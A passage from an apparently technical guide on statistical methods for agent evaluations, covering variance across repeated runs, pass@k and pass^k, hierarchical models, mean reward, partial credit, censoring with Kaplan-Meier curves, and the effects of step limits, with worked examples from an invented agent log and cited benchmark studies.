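The 8.7-point figure is a prediction of about how much A's score would typically differ from its true average on the same tasks if someone ran it on them again. Several groups have measured this variation by running real agents repeatedly.

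The largest of these experiments is the ten-pass study by Bjarnason and colleagues described earlier, which produced 60,000 trajectories. A trajectory is the full text of an episode, including the model's output and the responses of its tools. The study combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and two temperature settings, for twelve configurations. Within a configuration, the gap between the lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A single pass could have scored anywhere between its configuration's lowest and highest scores, which is why detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent.

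For all six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation at temperature zero was at least as large as at the normal temperature. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the apparent increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign that temperature zero reduced the variation.

The variation can start with a small difference in wording. For one agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the normal temperature and 56 at temperature zero. In one example at temperature zero, two attempts had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in phrasing. The first attempt went on to search a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

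Lowering the temperature also changes the agent being evaluated. One model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at the lower temperature. Miller advises against this and gives a theoretical reason. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies across questions, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gives its likelier answer, each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions. The total variance with one attempt per question stays the same, but more attempts can no longer reduce it.

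The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is for scores averaged over 500 tasks, and it would be wider in a smaller evaluation. The standard deviation between passes is √(w/n), where n is the number of episodes in a pass. A standard deviation of 1.5 points with 500 episodes implies that w is about 0.11. With the same w and 20 episodes, the standard deviation would be 7.5 points, five times as large. Ten passes typically span about three standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst would be about 23 points instead of 4.6.

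*WatchPoint* (2026), an evaluation of web-development agents, compared two passes by the same model at temperature zero on 50 projects with about 20 tasks each. In the second pass, a simulated user gave feedback, but only after a failed first attempt, so any difference between the first attempts was luck. The first-attempt outcome changed on 11.5% of tasks, which implies a typical difference of √(0.115/20), or about 8 percentage points, between two passes on one project. The largest change in a project's score was from 30% to 0%, and for another model it was from 60% to 25%. These are the worst cases among dozens of projects, but a reader who sees only one project can't tell whether it is one of them.

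Some agents vary much less, because they nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on any given task. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop computer tasks. All five scores were identical on 48 of them.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10 and had mixed results on only 35. The standard deviation between passes was 1.0 points for a score based on four attempts per task, whereas the binomial formula gives 1.75.

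Because results on the same task resemble each other, the binomial formula tends to overstate how much a score would change if the same agent repeated the same tasks, and it understates the uncertainty about new tasks. You can't tell how large either effect is from a log with one episode per task. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three attempts per problem were enough for a useful estimate, but they had 99 problems. With four tasks, even five attempts per task leave ρ very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for A's correlation runs from about 0 to 0.92.

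### pass@k and pass^k

An agent with a 70% success rate might succeed 70% of the time on every task, or it might always solve 70% of tasks and never solve the rest. Two measures based on repeated attempts distinguish these cases. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

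If the true success rate p on a task were known and the attempts were independent, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k would be pᵏ. In practice there are m recorded attempts, of which c succeeded. The standard estimates are the shares of all possible selections of k attempts that contain at least one success, or only successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. For A on task 4, with one success in five, there are 10 possible pairs of attempts. Four of them include the success and none has two, so pass@2 is 40% and pass^2 is 0%. The averages over the four tasks are:

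| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's pass@k | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| A's pass^k | 70% | 55% | 25% |

You can't calculate these figures from the overall success rate alone. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would have a pass@2 of 91% and a pass^2 of 49%. A's values are closer together because its attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

Both estimates need at least k attempts at every task, and when k equals the number of attempts, a single result can change them a lot. A's pass^5 of 25% comes entirely from task 1, where one failure would have reduced it to zero. The attempts should also be repeats of the same problem. A's five episodes per task had different starting conditions, so its pass^k reflects consistency across those conditions as well as across repeated attempts.

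Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5), so it could solve many tasks that it didn't solve dependably.

D'Oro and colleagues object to using pass@k for agents that operate software. The measure comes from code generation, where failed attempts do no harm because a model can write several programs, test each one separately and keep one that works. But if an agent sends a payment to the wrong person, the harm is done before it can try again. They argue that success on a single attempt is what matters for such an agent.

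They also showed that a high pass@k can require very little skill when a task always starts in the same state. They recorded successful episodes by a strong model and wrote a script that repeated their clicks and keystrokes without using any input from the screen. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with fixed starting states, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the starting state, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%. They prove that in a fully predictable environment, the expected success rate of such a script equals the original agent's pass@k.

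The objection is weaker when failed attempts are harmless and a reliable check can identify a success, as when an agent proposes code changes in a sandbox and tests decide which to keep. pass@k then fairly measures what the agent and the check can achieve together. pass^k is more relevant when a user needs the agent to work every time.

### Hierarchical models

The methods so far estimate the variation between tasks from the log alone. A *hierarchical model* describes the tasks and the episodes together, as two levels of chance. In a simple version, y is the number of successes on a task in m episodes, and

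y ~ Binomial(m, p)

logit(p) = μ + u, with u ~ Normal(0, σ²).

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution". The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts a probability to a scale without limits, so the model can't predict a success rate above 100%. Each task has its own u, while μ and σ describe the whole population of tasks. A Bayesian analysis also puts priors on μ and σ and produces a joint posterior for all the quantities.

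Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute built *HiBayES*, a software package for such models. They argue that the models remain dependable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where methods based on the normal approximation tend to fail. This advantage comes from *partial pooling*, which uses results on one task to help estimate the others and pulls extreme task scores towards the average. The models can also handle unequal numbers of episodes and extra levels such as subject areas.

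The binomial part of the model can still fit agents poorly. On GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues found that models usually passed or failed every attempt at a task. They therefore used a *Beta-Binomial* model, which adds another level of chance:

θ ~ Beta(pκ, (1 − p)κ)

y ~ Binomial(m, θ).

Here p is the success rate that the rest of the model predicts for a task, θ is the agent's actual rate on it, and κ controls how much θ varies around p. When κ is small, many actual rates are close to 0 or 1, and the counts vary more than a binomial model allows (*overdispersion*). If p is the same for all tasks, the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(κ + 1), so A's correlation of 0.375 corresponds to a κ of about 1.7.

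*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) combines this with a Rasch model, in which logit(p) is the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. The Beta-Binomial version fitted much better on a mathematics competition and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, found the same improvement in fit. A single difficulty score for each task evidently doesn't explain all the similarity between repeated attempts, perhaps because a particular agent can be unusually good or bad at a particular task.

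*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap over individual items and a cluster bootstrap. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates as the amount of data changed. The cluster bootstrap's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical models' estimates.

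However, an estimate may be stable either because the model uses the data efficiently or because the prior largely determines it. The second becomes more likely when there are few tasks. The GAIA analysis by Luettgau and colleagues had only about 10 attempts per task and model, but its 165 tasks and 11,650 total attempts provided plenty of data about how tasks differ. A's log has only four tasks from which to estimate σ.

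In a Beta-Binomial model with an average success rate of 70%, A's results on those four tasks are only about twice as likely if ρ is 0.375 as if ρ is 0, and about 2.5 times as likely as if ρ is 0.6. Neither ratio is strong evidence about ρ. Yet the standard error for new tasks would be about 10 points with a ρ of 0 and about 19 points with a ρ of 0.6. An analyst's prior can therefore nearly double or halve the reported uncertainty, and nobody can tell from the log which prior was right.

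The defaults in published examples can make this worse. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which the standard deviation between subject areas is almost certainly below 0.2 on the logit scale, or about 4 percentage points near a success rate of 70%. They had thousands of answers per subject area, enough to override the prior. Applying the same prior to A's four tasks would attribute the difference between rates of 100% and 20% mostly to luck and give an interval close to the one for independent episodes.

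Luettgau and colleagues answer the general criticism of priors by saying that priors are at least explicit, so other researchers can challenge them, and that an analyst can check in advance what results a prior implies. They add that evaluators often know something about similar models and tasks. With four tasks, such outside knowledge is the main reason to use a hierarchical model. If other agents have attempted many tasks of the same kind, an analyst can use their results to estimate how much such tasks usually differ, which can't be estimated from A's log. The correlation of 0.74 from the programming problems would be a weaker guide, since those problems required a single answer and A takes up to 50 steps on each task.

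## Reading mean reward

A success rate gives a success after 8 steps the same weight as one after 46. Mean reward also counts the cost. In the invented log each success earns 1 and each step costs 0.01, so

mean reward = success rate − 0.01 × mean number of steps.

A's 20 episodes took 512 steps, or 25.6 on average, so its mean reward is 0.70 − 0.256 = 0.444. An agent that succeeded 60% of the time but averaged 15.6 steps would have the same mean reward.

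| Ending | Episodes | Returns | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 14 | 0.54 to 0.92 | 0.552 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | −0.06 and −0.10 | −0.008 |
| Truncated | 4 | −0.50 each | −0.100 |
| All | 20 | | 0.444 |

No episode had a return close to the mean of 0.444. The nearest was 0.54, from A's slowest success. The mean describes what A earns over many episodes, but not what happens in a typical one.

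This formula penalizes a quick wrong answer far less than working until the limit without success, so an agent that is likely to fail earns more reward by giving up early.

### How reward and success can disagree

On task 4, A succeeded once in five episodes and had an average return of −0.212. Suppose another agent matched A on the first three tasks but always gave up on task 4 at step 10, for an average return of −0.10 on that task. Overall, it would have a higher mean reward than A (0.472 against 0.444) despite a lower success rate (65% against 70%).

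Under this formula, an agent that continues from step 10 instead of giving up loses another 0.40 if it reaches the limit and gains 0.64 if it succeeds at step 46. Continuing therefore raises expected reward only if the chance of success is above 0.40/(0.40 + 0.64), or 38%.

Training can push agents into this kind of behaviour. In one experiment in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents had to find their way along a path, and each step off it incurred a small penalty. The best strategy was the same with or without the penalty, because an agent that knew the path could avoid being penalised. Yet with the penalty, every type of neural network tested had a final success rate of zero. The agents stayed where they knew it was safe until the episode's 128-step limit. A matching penalty did not have this effect in a second environment,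 which had no safe place to wait.

Partial credit can also make the rankings disagree. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) evaluated four models on simulated banking work, including 25 tasks that each gave the agent a single assignment. Each model attempted each of these tasks eight times. An attempt scored zero if it failed a mandatory requirement; otherwise, its score was the weighted share of requirements it met.

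| Model | Zero | Partial | Full | Mean reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95 | 28 | 77 | 0.513 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 112 | 4 | 84 | 0.438 | 42.0% |

Gemini's 28 partial scores averaged about 0.91, which added 0.128 to its mean reward. Opus had only four, which added 0.018. The disagreement came from these partial scores, because Gemini more often finished the essential work but missed something smaller. Neither model's lead was large enough to rule out chance.

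Either ranking can be valid. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes a success score from a utility score, which trades success against resources such as money or time. The two scores measure different things and can select different agents. A firm that pays for every step might reasonably prefer the agent that gives up on task 4, if the step penalty reflects the firm's real costs. That agent averages 17.8 steps, 7.8 fewer than A, and succeeds 5 percentage points less often. It therefore has the higher mean reward only if the penalty per step exceeds 0.05/7.8, or about 0.0064. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, A would have the higher mean reward.

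### An interval for the mean

The usual interval for a mean return comes from Student's t-distribution:

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the returns. For A, s is 0.56, so the standard error is 0.56/√20 = 0.125. The multiplier for 20 observations is 2.09, and the 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.71.

This calculation treats the episodes as independent, but they are not. An estimate of A's mean reward on new tasks should start from the four task averages: 0.892, 0.536, 0.560 and −0.212. Their standard error is 0.233, and with the multiplier of 3.18 for four tasks, the interval runs from −0.30 to 1.19. The highest possible return is 0.99, so the log provides almost no information about that mean.

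The t interval also assumes that the returns are roughly normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their average to be. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting the values to check. A's returns fall into separate groups, with a long tail on the low side. With such a tail, a t interval doesn't reach low enough, so it falls entirely above the true mean more often than entirely below it.

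More data only slowly corrects the t interval's errors on skewed data. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) examines 1,664 repair times from a telephone company, most of them short and a few very long. A 95% interval should miss the true mean 2.5% of the time on each side, but the t interval missed it 3.5% of the time on one side. For data from an exponential distribution, a standard example of skew, the t interval needs at least 5,000 observations before it misses between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side.

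A single extreme episode can distort the mean and its interval more. Suppose the reward formula also deducted points for harm, and one of A's truncated episodes had a return of −10 instead of −0.50. The mean would fall from 0.444 to −0.03, and the interval would stretch from −1.16 to 1.09. A reader can at least see that this interval is uninformative. But a log of 20 episodes can easily miss a rare event, as with the file deletions earlier, and the interval would then look precise even though it left out the largest penalty.

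Patterson and colleagues show the same problem with training runs. In their example, about 5% of the agents that one algorithm produced performed very badly. A sample of ten agents has about a 60% chance of containing none of these. Theirs contained none, and the t interval and bootstrap interval computed from it both missed the true mean.

### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The percentile bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, but, as with success rates, it can't account for outcomes missing from the log. It also doesn't account for how poorly a small sample measures the spread. For A, it gives an interval of about 0.19 to 0.67, roughly 9% narrower than the t interval.

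Hesterberg calculated that, for normally distributed data, an interval with these faults misses the true mean on each side about 3.6% of the time with 20 observations and 7.7% with five, instead of 2.5%. People tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which Hesterberg calls "backward".

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons of algorithms, because performance across training runs is often far from normally distributed. They acknowledge that it needs more data, and in their example it became accurate at around 20 runs. Hesterberg found the t interval more accurate than the bootstrap for exponential data up to a sample size of 34. For 20 episodes, the t interval is the better choice, but it should come with a list of the returns so readers can see the tail.

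### Medians and trimmed means

The median of A's returns is 0.745. It depends only on the two middle values, so it would be the same if all six failures had returns of −10. The interquartile mean, which researchers also use across training runs, is the average of the returns left after dropping the highest quarter and the lowest quarter. For A it is 0.652, but the five lowest returns that it drops include all four truncated episodes.

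These statistics describe A's more ordinary episodes. They help when a few values are extreme for reasons that have little to do with the question, such as a fault in the scoring software, but mislead when the extreme episodes are the failures the reader wants to know about. In Patterson and colleagues' example of a simulated moon lander, some agents flew off into space and collected enormous negative rewards. Leaving them out would have hidden a real weakness of the algorithm.

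Excluding outliers by a fixed rule raises the same issue on a smaller scale. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares each run's score with those of a trivial solution and a reference solution, and excludes runs that score more than ten times as far from the trivial solution as the reference solution does. Only 7 of 1,647 completed runs were excluded, all on one task. One such score could shift the mean of 20 runs by more than half the gap between the trivial and reference scores, which is a good reason for the rule. But six of the seven failures it removed came from the smaller model. Readers can judge the effect only because the paper gives the rule and the number of exclusions.

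The step limit also affects the mean reward by cutting episodes short. A's four truncated episodes each have a return of −0.50 because the limit is 50 steps. With a limit of 100, the mean reward would fall to 0.344 if all four failed, and rise to 0.624 if all four succeeded at step 60. Mean rewards from evaluations with different step limits are therefore not comparable.

### Partial-credit scores

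Many tasks have several parts, and giving credit for each part can make every episode more informative. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of μ, their variance is at most μ(1 − μ), and only all-or-nothing scores reach that maximum.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), seven models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks five times each. Four earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of attempts. Their average partial-credit scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. But scores varied between attempts at the same task, with an average standard deviation of 7.3 to 16.9 points, depending on the model.

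This variation is easy to mistake for a real effect. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, scored attempts against a checklist for each task. Three failed attempts at one task scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, a difference that pass/fail scoring hides. Qin and colleagues also compared attempts with and without access to written guidance. In 879 pairs, both attempts had the same pass/fail result, but the checklist score was more than 0.10 higher with guidance in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. They interpret these differences as effects that pass/fail scoring misses. Some probably are, but luck alone would also produce about as many gains as losses.

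Repeated attempts show how large the luck can be. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, evaluated agents on office work in real business software, which they reset to the same state before each attempt. One task was to process an expense claim across three applications. Three of the models attempted it three times:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
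| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Qwen scored far above Gemini on the first attempt and far below it on the third. On another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.00, 0.21 and 0.68. Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the usual variation is probably smaller.

Scores can swing this much because the parts of a task depend on each other. In a third task, Claude Opus 4.6 created a customer record for a person instead of the person's company. The check for that record was worth only 1 point out of 33, but four later checks, worth 9 points in total, required the company's records and failed too. The 18 checks in this task therefore provide far fewer than 18 independent observations.

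A high partial score also doesn't imply a high success rate. If an agent passed each of 12 independent checks 95% of the time, its average score would be 0.95, but it would pass all 12 on only 54% of tasks. In SaaS-Bench, GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 (43.8% against 37.0%) but completed fewer of the 106 tasks (two, or 1.9%, against four, or 3.8%). These counts are too small to show which model completes tasks more often.

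### When a report gives only a mean

A list of each episode's return, task and ending is the most useful thing to ask for. From it, a reader can see the groups and any extreme values, and can calculate every interval above.

The next is the reward formula. Given only A's mean of 0.444, the number of episodes, the formula and the step limit, a reader could work out that A succeeded in between 10 and 18 of its 20 episodes. The mean number of steps would settle it, since 0.444 + 0.256 = 0.70. *ViStep-RL* (2026) derives a similar limit for a reward with partial credit. If no return exceeds 1 and no incomplete episode earns more than 1 − α, then

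completion rate ≥ 1 − (1 − mean return)/α.

With an α of 0.5, for instance, a mean return of 0.9 guarantees a completion rate of at least 80%. This holds for the true mean, so when the mean is estimated from a few episodes, the bound on the completion rate is uncertain too.

Papers often omit the reward formula or describe it incompletely. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars in detail. Only one fully described its reward function, the conditions for ending an episode and related settings. After writing to the papers' authors, Knox and colleagues could use nine of the reward functions to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven gave the crash the higher return. Under those seven, a higher mean reward could have meant more dangerous driving.

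It also matters whether the agent was trained on the reward. If it was, a higher mean reward shows that training improved what it was meant to improve, but success needs a separate check. *WebShop* (2022) trained an agent to shop in a simulated online store, first by imitating human shoppers and then on the reward. The reward depends on how many of the requested features, options and price limits a purchase satisfies, and only the maximum reward counts as success. On 500 test instructions, the further training raised the average reward from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, while the success rate went from 29.1% to 28.7%. That decline is too small to mean much, but the whole gain in reward came from purchases that were only partly right.

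## Reading step counts and truncation rates

A reader can calculate three different mean step counts for agent A from the invented log.

| Episodes included | Calculation | Mean steps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 296/14 | 21.1 | How long does A take when it succeeds? |
| All episodes | 512/20 | 25.6 | How many steps does an attempt use? |
| All, with every failure counted as 50 | 596/20 | 29.8 | How long is the wait for a success, if waiting stops at step 50? |

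A's mean step count over successful episodes leaves out the episodes that were hardest for A. Its only success on task 4 took 46 steps, and without that episode the mean would drop from 21.1 to 19.2. Solving a hard task can therefore make an agent look slower.

The mean over all episodes is the right figure for a budget, since failed attempts use steps too. As a measure of speed, however, it favours an agent that fails quickly. If A's four truncated episodes had ended with wrong answers at step 10, the mean would fall from 25.6 to 17.6 with no extra successes. Steps per success (total steps divided by successes) would fall from 36.6 to 25.1. That reduction matters to someone who can recognise a wrong answer and try again.

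In the third mean, a wrong answer at step 6 counts the same as a truncation at step 50, because neither produced a success. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval for this mean would run from 22 to 38 steps. For new tasks of the same kind, the interval based on the four task averages runs from about 5 steps to the limit of 50.

Comparing the mean step count of successful attempts with that of failed ones can mislead. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT 5.5 attempt 165 tasks on simulated websites, with and without written guidance. On the 20 tasks it solved only with guidance, it averaged 8.9 actions with guidance and 15.0 without, which the paper presents as a gain in efficiency. But on these tasks every attempt with guidance succeeded and every attempt without it failed, seven of them after reaching the 25-action limit, so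 the comparison doesn't show that guidance made successful attempts faster.

Plotting the share of trials solved within each step budget avoids the choice between means. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares robot-planning agents this way. It presents these curves as more informative than mean steps because each trial was a series of two or three tasks and a failed trial could end early. The paper's agent solved all 25 trials, while three rivals solved 14 to 16. In one of the five settings, a rival also solved all five of its trials, so the means can be compared fairly there. The rival averaged 829 steps and the paper's agent averaged 847. The same kind of curve for A reaches 50% at step 24 and 70% at step 46.

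### The truncation rate

Four of A's 20 episodes hit the step limit, a truncation rate of 20% with a Wilson interval from 8% to 42%. That interval assumes independent episodes, but three of the four truncations were on task 4. The interval for new tasks, calculated from the four task rates, reaches 65%.

A low truncation rate isn't necessarily good, because an agent that always answers wrongly at step 2 has a rate of zero. A report should therefore also give the rate of wrong answers, which for A is 10% (3% to 30%). Reports sometimes give the share of failures that were truncations instead. For A that is four of six, or 67%, but with so few failures the interval is 30% to 90%.

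### Censoring and the Kaplan-Meier curve

An episode truncated at step 50 gives only a lower limit on the agent's time to success. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Dropping censored episodes makes an agent look faster than it is, and so does recording them as successes at step 50.

The *Kaplan-Meier curve*, which comes from research on patient survival, uses each episode for as long as it was running. At every step where a success occurs, let n be the number of episodes still running just before that step and d the number that succeed at it. The estimated share that has not yet succeeded by step t is

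S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all success steps up to t.

A's results on task 2 show how this works. Four episodes succeeded, at steps 15, 18, 22 and 27, and one reached the limit.

| Step | Still running before it | Factor | S after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 18 | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 22 | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 27 | 2 | 1/2 | 20% |

The estimated success rate by step 50 is therefore 80%, the same as the simple share of four in five. When all episodes have the same step limit, the method adds nothing to counting. It is useful when episodes stop at different steps, as they do under caps on tokens or clock time.

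Suppose a token cap had stopped the fifth episode at step 20. The episode would count as running at steps 15 and 18 but not afterwards, so the last two factors would be 1/2 and 0. The estimated success rate would be 100%, although only four of five episodes succeeded. The method assumes that a censored episode would have succeeded at the same rate as the ones still running. That is doubtful for a token cap, because a stuck agent may write more and reach the cap sooner.

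The *restricted mean* is the area under S up to a chosen step. For task 2 with its original limit, it is

15 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 + 23 × 0.2 = 26.4 steps,

which is also the average of 15, 18, 22, 27 and 50. It stops at step 50 because nobody knows when, or whether, the last episode would have succeeded. The figure of 29.8 in the first table is the restricted mean for all 20 episodes.

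These methods also work for events other than success. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave language models 20 chances to take a small reward immediately or keep waiting for a larger one. The event was taking the small reward. About 6% of the agents took it at the outset and 18% had taken it by the end, with a restricted mean time to taking it of 16.5 steps. An agent could leave the experiment early only by taking the small reward, so the ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve was suitable.

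### Why a wrong answer isn't censored

In A's full log, two episodes also ended early with wrong answers, at steps 6 and 10. An analyst might treat them as censored because they too stopped without a success. The calculation would then go as follows.

1. After the wrong answer at step 6, 19 episodes are still running. Successes at steps 8 and 9 reduce S to 18/19 × 17/18 = 17/19.
2. After the wrong answer at step 10, 16 episodes are still running. Twelve of them succeed and four reach the limit, which multiplies S by 4/16.
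3. S(50) is 17/19 × 4/16 = 22%, so the estimated success rate by step 50 is 78%.

The true share of successful episodes in the log is 14 of 20, or 70%. An agent that has submitted a wrong answer cannot succeed later in that episode, but the formula spreads the weight of the two episodes with wrong answers over those still running, most of which succeeded. The restricted mean is also wrong, at 27.7 steps instead of 29.8.

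The error can be far larger. If an agent answered wrongly within 10 steps in 19 of 20 episodes and succeeded at step 30 in the other, this calculation would give a success rate of 100% instead of 5%.

The 78% is how often A would succeed if something prevented its wrong answers and those episodes then went like the rest. We can't tell from the log whether they would.

*Cumulative incidence* is the share of episodes that have succeeded by each step, allowing for episodes that end in other ways. Each step with a success adds the share of episodes that haven't yet ended in any way, multiplied by the fraction of those that succeed at that step. At step 8, 19 of the 20 episodes are still running and one succeeds, which adds 19/20 × 1/19 = 5%. At step 11, 16 are still running and one succeeds, which adds 16/20 × 1/16 = 5%. The 14 successes add up to 70%. The same calculation gives 10% for wrong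 answers, and the remaining 20% of episodes are still running at step 50.

### Hard failures and timeouts on a real robot

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies this distinction to a robot arm that moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy works at Positronic Robotics, whose software ran the evaluation, but none of the four models tested is the company's own. The models turn camera images into movements, and all four learned the task from the same 449 demonstrations.

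The data cover about 995 episodes, and in 396 of them a person controlled the arm remotely. Each model has about 35 episodes per type of object. An episode includes several items, and the measurement is the time in seconds to place each one. The operator didn't know which model was running.

An episode counts as never succeeding if it ends in a hard failure, which is an item lost outside the workspace, a dropped item that the robot never recovered, or a safety stop. Timeouts, which ended 64% to 89% of episodes depending on the model, are censored because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it". The model ACT lost the largest share of items but caused no safety stops, while SmolVLA caused them in 12% of episodes.

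Three reasonable summaries of the same curves produced different rankings:

| Model | Placed within 30 seconds | Restricted mean up to 240 seconds | Chance of beating the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 51% | 77.2 | 9.5% |
| OpenPI | 47% | 77.7 | 10.0% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 | 13.4% |

The human's restricted mean was 10.5 seconds. ACT was very fast more often than the other two but did worse over longer times, so its curve crosses theirs. When curves cross, ranking the agents by a single number requires choosing which part of the curve matters more.

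To test whether two models differ at all, Arkhangelskiy uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two models' curves, averaged over the four objects. In repeated samples from the recorded episodes, this test distinguished GR00T from ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 episodes per model and object, and OpenPI from ACT with 30. It did not reliably distinguish OpenPI from GR00T. Tests that compared success within 30 or 60 seconds, or the restricted mean, didn't reach 80% for any of the three pairs with up to 30 episodes.

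Those detection rates are probably too optimistic. Resampling treats the gaps in the recorded data as real, and the largest gap between two small samples is above zero even if the models are identical. The test didn't find a significant difference between OpenPI and GR00T on the full data (p = 0.12), but it found one in 63% of the smaller resampled sets.

The paper also reports that its test needs about 30 times fewer episodes than a comparison of success rates. For the success-rate comparison, it uses a calculated requirement of 600 to 1,500 paired episodes per object to detect an assumed difference of 5 percentage points. The paper's own formula gives about 310 to 780 pairs, which halves the ratio. The required number of pairs is also roughly inversely proportional to the square of the assumed difference, so a 10-point difference would need about a quarter as many. Arkhangelskiy acknowledges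 that the multiplier depends on the chosen baseline and on these particular curves. The narrower finding, that a test on whole curves can detect differences that a success rate at one time limit misses, is still useful.

Keeping hard failures in the Kaplan-Meier calculation as episodes with an infinite time to success gives the right answer if every episode has the same limit, as in A's log, but not if timeouts come at different times. Suppose 10 of 20 episodes fail at step 5, five reach a limit at step 10, and the other five, with a longer limit, succeed at step 20. Cumulative incidence gives a success rate of 50%, because half the episodes were still running after step 5 and all those observed until step 20 succeeded. Keeping the 10 failures in the calculation gives 5 successes among the 15 episodes still counted at step 20, or 33%. In PhAIL the clock restarts with each item, so timeouts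 come at different times and the later parts of its curves may be too low.

### What a step limit does to a score

A's log shows what its results would have been under lower limits, if A had behaved in the same way.

| Step limit | Success rate | Truncation rate | Mean steps in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 60% | 11.5 |
| 25 | 50% | 40% | 15.2 |
| 30 | 60% | 30% | 17.4 |
| 50 | 70% | 20% | 21.1 |
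| Above 50 | 70% to 90% | 0% to 20% | unknown |

The last row is a range because the four truncated episodes might all have succeeded with more steps, or none might have. The success rate cannot exceed 90% because two episodes ended in wrong answers. A lower step limit makes A look less capable and faster, because its slow successes become truncations. Two agents evaluated under different limits should be compared at the lower limit.

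Such re-scoring can reverse a ranking. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B answer 2,000 questions about long conversation histories, which it searched with one of two memory systems. They then scored the finished episodes under different limits on the number of searches.

| Memory system | No limit | At most 2 searches | At most 3 | At most 5 |
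|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| LiCoMemory | 63.1% | 52.2% | 53.6% | 63.1% |

The agent searched only once with HippoRAG, so HippoRAG's score doesn't change. Both scores are correct, but a firm limited to two searches per question would choose differently from one that can run five.

Re-scoring is valid only if the agent would have acted the same way under the other limit. That is plausible when the agent doesn't know the limit and the software stops it, but not when the agent knows its budget, receives a warning near the end or gets a last chance to answer. An agent told that it has 25 steps may skip checks or submit its best guess at step 25, so its real score at that limit could be above or below 50%.

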